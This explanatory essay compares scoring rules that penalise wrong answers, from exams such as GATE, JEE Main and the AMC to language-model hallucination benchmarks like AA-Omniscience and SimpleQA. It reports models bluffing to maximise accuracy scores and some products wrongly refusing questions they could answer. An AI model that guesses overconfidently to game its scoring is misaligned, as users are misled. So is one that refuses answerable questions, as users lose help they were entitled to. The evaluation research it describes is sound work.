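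GATE's deduction and the 2015 contest's credit for blanks both have a threshold of 0.25, so people who care only about their expected score should make the same decisions under either rule. In *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal model students' choices and find that penalising errors and rewarding blanks are equivalent only if students are risk-neutral. They also show how to modify the two rules so that they stay equivalent for risk-averse students. An examiner who copies a threshold from another exam may therefore get different behaviour if one exam penalises errors and the other rewards blanks.

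### Guessing as noise

The main statistical argument for a penalty is that guessing adds luck to scores. Suppose Ann knows the answers to 24 of 40 four-option questions, Ben knows 20, and neither has any idea about the rest. If both leave the rest blank, Ann beats Ben by 4 points every time. If both guess, Ann expects 28 right answers and Ben 25, but luck typically moves the gap by about 2.6 answers in either direction. Ben then ties or beats Ann about one time in six.

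Deducting a third of a point per error doesn't fix this if both of them still guess, because the order of their scores stays the same. The penalty helps only when it persuades people to leave questions blank. Frary similarly points out that a very lucky guesser does just as well, relative to others, under formula scoring as under number-right scoring, contrary to the common belief that formula scoring removes the gains from lucky guesses. He adds that lucky people who ignore the instructions gain more than lucky people who follow them.

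How much a blank improves measurement depends on what the person would have done instead. Lord argued for formula scoring on the assumption that people who leave a question blank under the penalty would otherwise have guessed at random. If so, blanks remove luck without losing information, and Lord proved that formula scores estimate ability better. The evidence Frary summarises on this assumption is mixed. In 1984 William Angoff and William Schrader, using large samples, found no reason to think that people would do better than chance on the questions they had omitted. Two years later Mark Albanese reanalysed their data and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. Frary's own 1982 simulation compared six ways of answering and scoring a test of moderate difficulty with no time pressure, and formula scoring showed no discernible advantage in reliability or validity.

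A penalty should help less on a moderately difficult test than on some others, because few examinees are completely ignorant on many questions. Frary recommends considering formula scoring when many people can't rule out even one option on a large share of the questions. This can happen on a test of speed, where people who run out of time would otherwise fill in the remaining answers at random, or on a very hard qualifying test with a low pass mark, which a candidate could pass with a lot of guessing. He prefers number-right scoring for most classroom tests and professional licensing exams.

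### A high penalty even for risk-averse students

The usual objection to penalties is that they disadvantage cautious people. The economists Javier Gardeazabal and María Paz Espinosa argue that this harm is real but small. *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (Gardeazabal and Espinosa Alejos, 2010) starts from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. These models usually don't include a decision about whether to answer, so the paper adds one. Each simulated student responds to the penalty in the way that is best for that student, and some students are risk-averse. The simulations then weigh the reduction in error from lucky guesses against the lower scores of risk-averse students.

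The best penalty in their simulations is relatively high, because the disadvantage to risk-averse students is small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevents. The working-paper version, *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, reports that this result holds whether students either know an answer or don't, or have partial knowledge. It also holds when risk aversion is related to knowledge, when the examiner rescales the scores in different ways, and when the test has a pass mark. The best test in the simulations has an average difficulty close to the students' average level of knowledge and a wide spread between easy and hard questions.

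Luck in guessing can affect scores more than the unfair advantage bold students have over cautious ones. Suppose two students can each rule out one of the four options on 12 questions. With c = 1/3, the bold student guesses among the remaining three and gains 12 × 1/9 = 1.33 points on average, while the cautious one leaves all 12 blank. This average gap comes from temperament, but luck typically moves the bold student's total by about 2.2 points in either direction. If the examiner raises the penalty to slightly more than 1/2, both students should omit all 12 questions, which removes both the unfair gap and the luck.

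But with the higher penalty, both students get the same marks on those questions as somebody who couldn't rule out any options. Direr's *How to score a multiple choice test?* describes this trade-off in general terms. Omission removes the error that comes from chance but introduces a measurement error of its own. In *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, Direr reached his conclusion that the least able should omit, except on very long tests, by looking for the marks for errors and blanks that minimize the average squared difference between scores and ability. His examinees are loss-averse, meaning that they weigh a lost point more heavily than a gained one.

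These results support a penalty above the traditional one, or at least one large enough to make candidates leave some questions blank, but they don't show that such a penalty is fair. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias multiple choice exams* accepts that negative marking should measure ability more accurately and so produce a stronger admitted class, but notes that it discriminates against risk-averse candidates. A university may welcome the more accurate ranking, but a capable applicant who lost a place through caution has little reason to accept it. Simulations also can't show how often real candidates leave questions blank, or which candidates do.

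### Net scores for language models

For a language model, the simplest fixed penalty is 1. The score is then the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, often called a net score, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. Formula scoring gives the same penalty for true-or-false questions, where k = 2 and 1/(k − 1) = 1. But researchers usually test models for hallucination on open-ended questions, where the odds of a lucky guess can't justify a penalty of 1, because with hundreds of possible answers, as in the birthday example, 1/(k − 1) is close to zero. The justification has to be that a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good.

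Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give roughly this reason. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without a search engine or other tools. The main result is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions)

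The index ranges from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is correct. A model that gives as many correct answers as incorrect ones scores 0, which Jackson and colleagues interpret as neutral reliability.

The benchmark also has a category for partially correct answers, which are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. They score 0, like an abstention. This changes the threshold slightly, because answering raises the expected score whenever a correct answer is more likely than an incorrect one. A model that estimates a 40 per cent chance of being correct, 25 per cent of being partially correct and 35 per cent of being wrong should answer, even though it is less than 50 per cent confident of being correct.

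When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but both made more errors than Claude. Artificial Analysis updates the results as companies release new models.

Jackson and colleagues report hallucination rates for several models. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. For Claude 4.1 Opus, that share follows from its accuracy and index. The table uses these shares to work out what each model would have scored under other penalties. The shares are approximate because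 the published percentages are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong (approx.) | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 20 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |

Under the penalty of 1, a model that refused every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point, which would lower the threshold to one-third. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, while one that refused everything would still score 0. In practice, no model came close to refusing everything. The most cautious attempted 42 per cent of the questions, and the next most cautious 65 per cent.

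Most models rank below a blank sheet because they gave more wrong answers than right ones on these questions. A user who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good would have been better off without them, so the low ranking isn't necessarily a fault in the metric. But whether a model scores above zero depends on the questions as well as the model. Jackson and colleagues filtered out easy questions so that the benchmark would stay hard for the best models. On an easier set, the same models could all have positive scores.

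A bigger weakness is that the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that abstains when it is 70 per cent sure and one that answers when it is 30 per cent sure are both following the prompt, yet both lose points because they are on the wrong side of a threshold it doesn't mention.

### How small a penalty changes the order

In the article that announced their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent of the questions correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by 2 points. With a penalty c, the average scores per question are

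gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 0.26c
o4-mini: 0.24 − 0.75c

They are equal when 0.49c = 0.02, which gives c of about 0.04. Any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

| Penalty c | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1/4 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |

O4-mini gave 2 more right answers than its rival for every 49 additional wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is 2/49, or about 0.04. Someone who prefers o4-mini must therefore believe that one right answer makes up for more than about 24 wrong ones. In the separate experiment on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the results without scoring instructions give a break-even penalty of about 0.08, also very small.

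The best argument for a fixed penalty on AI benchmarks is that nobody needs to know exactly how harmful an error is to see that o4-mini's extra guesses weren't worth the errors they caused. Even the old SAT's quarter-point penalty would have shown this. A fixed penalty is the smallest scoring change that would rank o4-mini below the model that guessed less, and a benchmark that already records abstentions can add it without asking the models any new questions.

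At a penalty of 1, both models have negative scores, so a model that always abstained would beat them. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 and got 22 right. That is 46 per cent of its answers, slightly short of the 50 per cent it needed to avoid a negative score.

### Nobody can show which penalty is right

The exam boards haven't agreed on a threshold. JEE Main's is below chance, GATE's is at chance and the AMC's is above it, even though all three exams select strong students. The AMC has also changed its threshold. A blank on the AMC 12 earned 2 points before 2002, 2.5 points until 2006 and 1.5 afterwards, according to the AoPS Wiki, a reference site for competition mathematics (the MAA's manual dates the rise to 2003). With 6 points for a correct answer, the threshold went from 0.33 to 0.42 and then to 0.25.

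Theory hasn't settled the question either. *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers with similar models of how examinees respond have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the best size for the penalty. One reason is that the conclusion can depend heavily on what the researcher assumes about temperament. A student who feels a lost point twice as keenly as a gained one behaves as if the penalty were 2c. With c = 1/3, she answers only if she is at least 40 per cent sure, although 25 per cent would be enough. An examiner who thinks many students are like her, and who worries most about treating them unfairly, has reason to choose a small penalty or none, while one who worries most about lucky guesses has reason to choose a larger one.

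Tying the penalty to the odds of a lucky guess avoids this choice, but it works only for questions with a fixed list of options, and it sets the penalty at a level where a blind guesser gains nothing by stopping. For open-ended questions, somebody has to judge how bad an error is. Jackson and colleagues chose 1 and then suggested 0.5 as an alternative, but either number rests on a judgement about usefulness that a reader could reasonably reject. Their benchmark also applies the same penalty to questions about health and the humanities, although a wrong answer about health may matter far more.

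A defender of one fixed penalty can argue that a convention doesn't have to be exactly right. Candidates for JEE Main know the marking scheme in advance and can plan for it, and using the same penalty each year lets people compare results from different years. Any penalty above 0.04 ranks o4-mini and the model it is compared with in the same order, so choosing 0.5 or 1 doesn't affect their ranking.

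For other pairs of models, the ranking depends on the penalty. In the AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus gave about 20 more right answers per hundred questions than the more cautious Claude 4.5 Haiku, and about 9 more wrong ones. The break-even penalty is therefore a little over 2, which implies a confidence threshold of roughly 0.68. Opus is well ahead with a penalty of 1, but Haiku is ahead with a penalty of 3. A student who wants help remembering facts and will check them anyway should probably choose Opus, while a pharmacist with no time to check might prefer Haiku, so a single ranking can't be right for both.

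## The case for stating the penalty in the question

A single penalty that isn't stated in the question can't suit both a student who will check a model's answers and a pharmacist who has no time to. Kalai, Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang propose putting the scoring rule in the question. One test could then set a confidence threshold of 50 per cent and another 90 per cent, and a good model would answer more often in the first. Candidates for JEE Main or GATE know the marking scheme in advance, but language models usually don't, because most benchmarks that penalise errors apply the penalty during scoring without stating it in the question.

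### From confidence targets to open rubrics

In their September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggest ending each question with an "explicit confidence target", an instruction that gives both the threshold and the scoring. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A benchmark could also put this in the system message, the text that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A threshold of 0 corresponds to ordinary accuracy, and the instruction would then be to make a best guess, as in an exam. Prompts usually leave penalties unstated, but Kalai and colleagues cite a notable exception, the 2025 "risk-informing" prompts of Wu and colleagues, which named the points at stake.

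The *Nature* version of April 2026 describes such questions as having an open rubric, which means the test-taker can see how the marker scores errors and abstentions. If it can't, the rubric is closed. The new term is broader than the old one because an open rubric doesn't need a penalty. A plain accuracy test has an open rubric if it includes the instruction that "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". For a net score, Kalai and colleagues would state the two payoffs and add that the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right.

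The instruction's wording also changed, from mentioning a penalty in the preprint to mentioning credit for abstaining in the *Nature* experiment. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the *Nature* version, which at a threshold of 0.75 reads: "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct."

The two wordings set the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues prefer the credit wording because it is simpler, although performance seemed similar in a small trial with penalties. They still report results on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0.

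### One best behaviour at every threshold

Give the earlier student's four answers, at confidence 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25, to three students with different habits. The bold one always answers everything, the moderate one answers when she is more than half sure, and the timid one answers only when she is nearly certain. A fourth student, who knows just as much, reads the penalty before deciding. These are their expected totals:

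| Student | c = 1/4 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: answers all four | 1.69 | 0.3 | −3.4 |
| Moderate: answers two | 1.38 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Timid: answers one | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reads the penalty and adjusts | 1.69 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If the examiner hides the penalty, each of the first three students scores best at one value of it. The moderate student scores best at c = 1 because her habit happens to suit that penalty. The bold and timid students could both fairly complain that nobody told them the penalty. Kalai and colleagues make the same comparison with students who would "bicker" over an unspecified penalty. They argue that if the threshold is hidden, no model can be best in general unless it is always correct.

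Stating the penalty removes the conflict. The fourth student does at least as well as the others in every column because she makes the choice with the higher expected score on each question. A developer can aim for the same behaviour in a single model, without guessing which level of caution the benchmark's designers prefer. This is behavioural calibration, which the preprint also describes as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. Santosh Vempala, who gave a talk on the work by Kalai and colleagues, added that the target could change with the context.

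The preprint says only that a single model *may* be best at all thresholds. The hedge is needed because stating the rule removes differences in caution but not differences in knowledge. Suppose one model is certain of 30 answers out of 100 and has no idea about the rest, while another has an even chance on all 100. Both follow the stated rule perfectly. With no penalty, the second model scores 50 points and the first scores 30. With a penalty of 1, the first still scores 30 but the second scores 0. Even if every model were behaviourally calibrated, a leaderboard would need to show the scores at several thresholds or state how they are combined.

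Kalai and colleagues also argue that stating the penalty makes grading objective. They think developers would struggle to agree on the correct penalty, but developers don't have to agree if the instruction states the threshold. A marker can check whether a model did well under the rule it received, even if the threshold is arbitrary or random.

A random threshold even has a mathematical advantage. Let the examiner draw t uniformly between 0 and 1 for each question and give t points for abstaining. Take a model whose chance of being right is q but which behaves as though its confidence were s, answering whenever t is below s. Its average score is

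sq + (1 − s²)/2

This is highest when s = q, and any other value of s loses (s − q)²/2. A model that acts 90 per cent sure when it is right 60 per cent of the time loses 0.045 points per question. The model therefore does best by acting on an accurate confidence, although it never has to report one. Moon notes more generally that, apart from rescaling and a term that depends only on correctness, scores at single thresholds are the components of proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities.

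The preprint gives a practical reason for judging a model by its behaviour instead of its internal probabilities. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, and the model spreads its probability over them, so the probability of one particular sentence is a poor guide to its confidence in the fact. Observing what the model answers at each threshold avoids this problem. Moon derives two checks that hold for any model whose confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold. The share of questions it answers must not rise as t rises, and it must never answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. Failing either check rules out compliance, but passing both doesn't prove it, since a model that abstains on everything passes.

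The *Nature* paper also argues that a score should approximate how useful a response is to the person who asked. If the question doesn't state a penalty, an examiner has little basis for assuming that the person wants a confidence threshold of exactly 75 per cent. If it does, following the rule is part of what the person asked for. Kalai and colleagues consider it more reasonable to assume that people want a stated rule followed, and claim that scoring on this basis at least rewards a desirable behaviour.

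### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a technique that reduces hallucination. They gave all of SimpleQA to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, first without a rubric and then with a rubric for t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. GPT-4.1 marked the responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

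The technique is the two-answer consistency check. The model answers twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and abstains if they disagree. At t = 0, where the instructions forbid abstaining, it instead picks the better of its two answers. The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check, so a lucky draw in one condition doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers needed to run the bare questions only once, since they could mark those answers again under each penalty.

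These are the average scores per question for penalties of 0 and 1:

| Model | Hidden rule, c = 0 | Hidden rule, c = 1 | Stated rule, c = 0 | Stated rule, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
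| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under plain accuracy with a hidden rule and raises every score in the other three columns. All sixteen differences are statistically significant (P < 0.00001). Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage a developer to adopt the check, while closed-rubric accuracy discourages it.

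The second column complicates this conclusion. With a penalty of 1, the check helps all four models even though they weren't told the rule, so a hidden penalty would also have encouraged a developer to adopt the check. Stating the rule matters more at a penalty of 0, where the check lowers GPT-5's accuracy by seven points if the question omits the rule and raises it by one point if the instructions say to guess. Part of that gain arises because the check is designed to pick an answer instead of abstaining at t = 0, but the researchers could fairly make that change only because the question stated the rule.

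The models' results without the check are better evidence for stating the rule. At a penalty of 1, the instruction alone raised Gemini's score by 0.03, Claude's by 0.07, GPT-5's by 0.13 and Grok's by 0.20. With the check in place, the instruction added only 0.02 to 0.05. The check alone scored higher than the instruction alone for Gemini and GPT-5, the same for Claude and slightly lower for Grok.

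Claude's scores also illustrate the timid student's complaint. On the bare questions, it answered 37 per cent correctly and about 30 per cent incorrectly, and declined roughly a third, while GPT-5 declined only about 7 per cent. Claude trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on plain accuracy but by only 4 after the instructions told both models to guess, so most of the gap came from Claude's caution rather than a difference in knowledge.

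Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check each scored below zero at the higher penalties of 3 and 9. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them at both penalties. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The check improved all of these scores.

For the bare-question answers, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives each model's error rate. The accuracy and error rate then give its score under any other penalty. These results are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and they apply to models that did not know the rule.

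| Model, bare questions | Wrong | c = 3 | c = 9 | Wrong with check | c = 3 with check | c = 9 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | −0.1 | −1.8 | 9% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | −0.8 | −3.5 | 14% | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | −0.9 | −3.7 | 15% | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | −0.5 | −2.3 | 20% | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The check removes more than two-thirds of the errors for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third for Claude, which had already declined many questions. Even so, an error rate of 9 per cent is too high for a penalty of 9. The check can't detect an error when two answers agree and are both wrong.

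Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to compare models. They ran every model at its default settings, without tuning or adjusting for cost. Grok 4 cost $949.52 to run and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $154.40, according to the instructions that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy"*. The instructions list GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5, so there is some doubt about which version they tested. The researchers chose the consistency check for its simplicity and acknowledge that other techniques are more effective or cheaper. SimpleQA contains only short factual questions, so the results don't settle how open rubrics would work for software fixes or long essays.

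### Changing the tests that developers already watch

Kalai and colleagues don't think the field should respond to hallucination with another benchmark for it. They compare hallucination with the habit of starting too many responses with "Certainly". One small test is enough to fix that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. But a developer who improves a model's hallucination score by teaching it to abstain lowers its accuracy scores.

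On the bare questions, the consistency check raised GPT-5's net score by 0.23 and lowered its accuracy by 0.07. As a rough estimate, if it lowered scores by the same amount on other accuracy benchmarks, the losses on four of them would outweigh the gain on one hallucination test in a simple average. Most influential benchmarks count only correct answers, so they would outweigh one good new test. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues predict that if the main scoreboards "keep rewarding lucky guesses, models will keep learning to guess".

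They propose adding the instruction to tests that developers already report, such as the software repairs in SWE-bench. Under an open rubric with t = 0.75, a working patch would earn 1 point, a broken patch 0, and a statement that the model couldn't find a reliable fix 0.75. The tasks and automatic tests would stay the same, and the benchmark would only need a way to recognise an abstention.

This plan is attractive because a benchmark can keep its existing accuracy score as the headline figure, openly labelled as t = 0, and publish scores at other thresholds beside it. But someone still has to persuade the people who run the leaderboards to adopt it, which is why the preprint calls the problem "socio-technical". As of September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) still described four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, as offering no reward for declining to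 answer. Adding an instruction also costs money, because the models have to take the test again at each threshold, which a fixed penalty avoids.

### Behaviour outside the test

People almost never mention a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a rubric and keep bluffing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics have the advantage of resembling real use. They add that, unlike an open test, a closed test with scores suited to each context could measure whether a model recognises by itself which errors are serious, though assessing different harms is difficult.

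They reply that an open rubric shows a model when it is in an exam, so it can guess when the instructions call for it without guessing everywhere. GPT-5-mini already behaves a little like this, since it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions until the researchers told it to guess.

The reply works as a defence of developers who want to make their models cautious, because a cautious default doesn't lower a model's leaderboard score if benchmarks state their rules. But stating the rules doesn't reward a cautious default either, since a model that bluffs by default but follows stated rules would score just as well. Rewarding caution also requires testing models on questions that don't state the rules and penalising the errors.

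In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) deliberately hid the penalty from the products they tested, because they wanted to measure how cautious each product is as customers receive it. The penalty was 4, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.8. The products use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that they search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. The researchers work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

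The three products each answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, three times. The document collection didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions. A product that relies on its documents should decline these, so the researchers deducted 4 points for any answer to them, even a correct one.

| Product | Correct | Declined | Answered when the documents had no answer | Score at c = 4 |
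|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 times | 0.793 |
| OpenAI's | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 times | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai's | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 times | 0.767 |

Gemini ranks first on accuracy, but OpenAI's product overtakes it when the penalty is applied. An open rubric would have missed some of what this test found. Gemini's tendency to answer from memory is part of the product customers buy, and an instruction to be careful might have hidden it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because the Google and OpenAI products were instructed to rely on the documents and given wording for declining, while CustomGPT.ai's platform couldn't take such an instruction.

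The same results show why Kalai and colleagues object to hidden penalties. CustomGPT.ai's product was right 97.5 per cent of the time when it answered, yet it came last, although its gap to Gemini was not statistically significant. Some of its refusals were mistakes. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals even though the search had found the answer. But a product built for customers who want 95 per cent certainty would also decline more often than a threshold of 0.8 warrants, and the score can't distinguish that caution from mistakes. A hidden penalty is a reasonable way to test whether a product suits a particular customer, provided that it matches that customer's real penalty. For ranking models that serve everybody, the objection that hidden penalties are unfair still holds.

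### Long answers and unequal harm

Most of the examples in this debate have one short answer, but people also ask models for biographies, summaries and plans. The preprint suggests counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but concedes that degrees of error would be more natural. The strict rule gives odd results for long answers. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At t = 0.5 the model should refuse to write it, even though 19 of the 20 claims would be true on average.

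The model can leave out details instead of refusing outright. At t = 0.75, a biography with five such claims is acceptable, since it has a 77 per cent chance of being entirely true, but one with six is not. This fits the preprint's goal of the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. But a mark of right or wrong doesn't measure usefulness, so a single safe sentence would earn the same point as the five claims. Marking every claim separately, with +1 for a true one and −c for a false one, would reward detail above the threshold, but also padding with trivial truths. An open rubric for long answers would therefore need to define a useful claim, which would make the instruction longer than one line.

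Short answers can also fall between the categories. A model might hedge, give part of the answer, or ask what the user meant. In the preprint's example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model takes the question to be about mobiles. A clarifying question would be the best response, but a marker who sees only the question and the answer can't know that. Kalai and colleagues accept that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", but reply that it at least lets models express uncertainty, which the current choice between right and wrong doesn't. They also doubt that exact probabilities would solve the problem, since users wouldn't want a chatbot to say it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday.

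The three categories also treat all errors alike. An open rubric can partly fix this because each question comes with its own rule. A benchmark could set a threshold of 0.5 for questions about acronyms and 0.99 for questions about the capacity of elevators. But it would still penalize dangerous and harmless wrong answers to the same question equally, and somebody would have to choose the thresholds. The preprint's point about objectivity only partly resolves this, because a model can follow an arbitrary threshold, but its score is then weak evidence of whether it would be careful about elevators.

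### Faulty answer keys

Existing benchmarks contain mistakes, which matter more at high thresholds. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, that found faults in 6.49 per cent of the questions on average and in 57 per cent of the virology questions. In the worst case, where every fault leads the marker to reject the right answer, a model that knows everything would be marked right 93.5 per cent of the time. At a penalty of 9 it would average about 0.35 points per question instead of 1, and at any threshold above 0.935 it would do best to leave the whole test blank. On the virology questions it would do best to abstain even at a threshold of 0.5.

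If the marker wrongly rejects a fraction e of right answers, a model with confidence q should answer only when q(1 − e) > t, where t is the stated threshold, so its real threshold is t/(1 − e). With e = 0.0649 and t = 0.9, the real threshold is about 0.96, so a model that followed the stated one would answer too often. Markers can also be too lenient. Kalai and colleagues mention that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which makes bluffing score better than the rubric implies.

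This objection limits which old benchmarks are suitable for the proposal, but doesn't refute it. An accuracy score is still useful with a 6 per cent fault rate because every model loses roughly the same few points. A benchmark that states a threshold of 0.9 needs an answer key with far fewer faults. Such faults may partly explain the negative scores at a penalty of 9 in the SimpleQA experiment, though error rates of 28 to 47 per cent on the bare questions are too high for a few bad keys to explain.

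### What a low score means

An open rubric tests several abilities at once. Moon points out that to follow a stated threshold, a model must treat abstaining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A model that fails at any of these can get the same negative score. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 to overconfidence, but a model with sound confidence would also lose points if it ignored the number in the instruction.

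More abstaining at higher thresholds is weak evidence that a model applies the rule, because the instruction also allows it to abstain. In Moon's tests of smaller open models, how the prompt offered the option to abstain had far more effect than the stated threshold. Moon recommends that evaluations with stated rules report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The *Nature* proposal already includes several thresholds, so a benchmark that adopts it would collect most of these results without extra runs. According to the preprint, existing models may or may not be behaviourally calibrated.

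## The case for letting each user set the threshold

An open rubric gives a model its threshold, but an examiner still has to choose the number. Outside a test there is no examiner, and the person who asked the question usually bears the consequences of a wrong answer. The fourth view is that this person should set the threshold. A practical reason, given by He and colleagues, is that a fixed penalty represents a single attitude to risk, so a developer who trained a model with one generally has to retrain it or switch to another model when errors become more or less serious.

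### Why thresholds differ between people

In a hypothetical example, an accountant asks a model about a tax rule. A correct answer saves her the 10 minutes she would need to look it up. If the model abstains, she looks it up and is no worse off. A wrong answer goes into a client's tax return and takes 190 minutes to correct.

A traveller with no time to spare asks which of six trains goes to his town. If the model names the right one, he loses nothing. If it names the wrong one, he loses 90 minutes. If it abstains, he stays on the platform and still loses 60. The general formula for the threshold, (a − w)/(r − w), applies to both people.

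| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Threshold | Average result of an answer at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | +10 | 0 | −190 | 0.95 | −50 |
| Traveller | 0 | −60 | −90 | 0.33 | −27 |

On average, an answer with a confidence of 0.7 leaves the accountant 50 minutes worse off than an abstention would, but the traveller 33 minutes better off. A model with a single threshold must either answer both or abstain for both, so it makes the wrong choice for one of them whatever the threshold is.

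The loss from an abstention depends on what the person can do next. Suppose a guard nearby can direct the traveller to the right train in 5 minutes. An "I don't know" now delays him 5 minutes instead of 60, and his threshold rises from 0.33 to 85/90, or about 0.94. The question and the trains are the same as before, and a model could not tell from the wording that there is a guard. Someone stuck on a crossword can check a suggestion against the squares and loses almost nothing if it is wrong, so her threshold is close to 0.

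A benchmark designer can't see the guard, but a traveller who names his own threshold can take him into account.

### How much a badly set threshold loses

The user's own threshold is t* and the model's is t. On a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and an abstention 0, an error is worth −t*/(1 − t*). An answer at confidence q is then worth (q − t*)/(1 − t*) to her on average.

Suppose the model is calibrated, its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it answers whenever q is above t. Adding up the worth of all the answers between t and 1 gives an average value per question of

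(1 − t)(1 + t − 2t*)/(2(1 − t*))

The most she can get is (1 − t*)/2, when t = t*. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the loss from using the wrong threshold:

loss = (t − t*)²/(2(1 − t*))

The table shows what four users would get from models with different thresholds.

| User's own threshold t* | Model answers everything | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
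| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | −4 | −0.75 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

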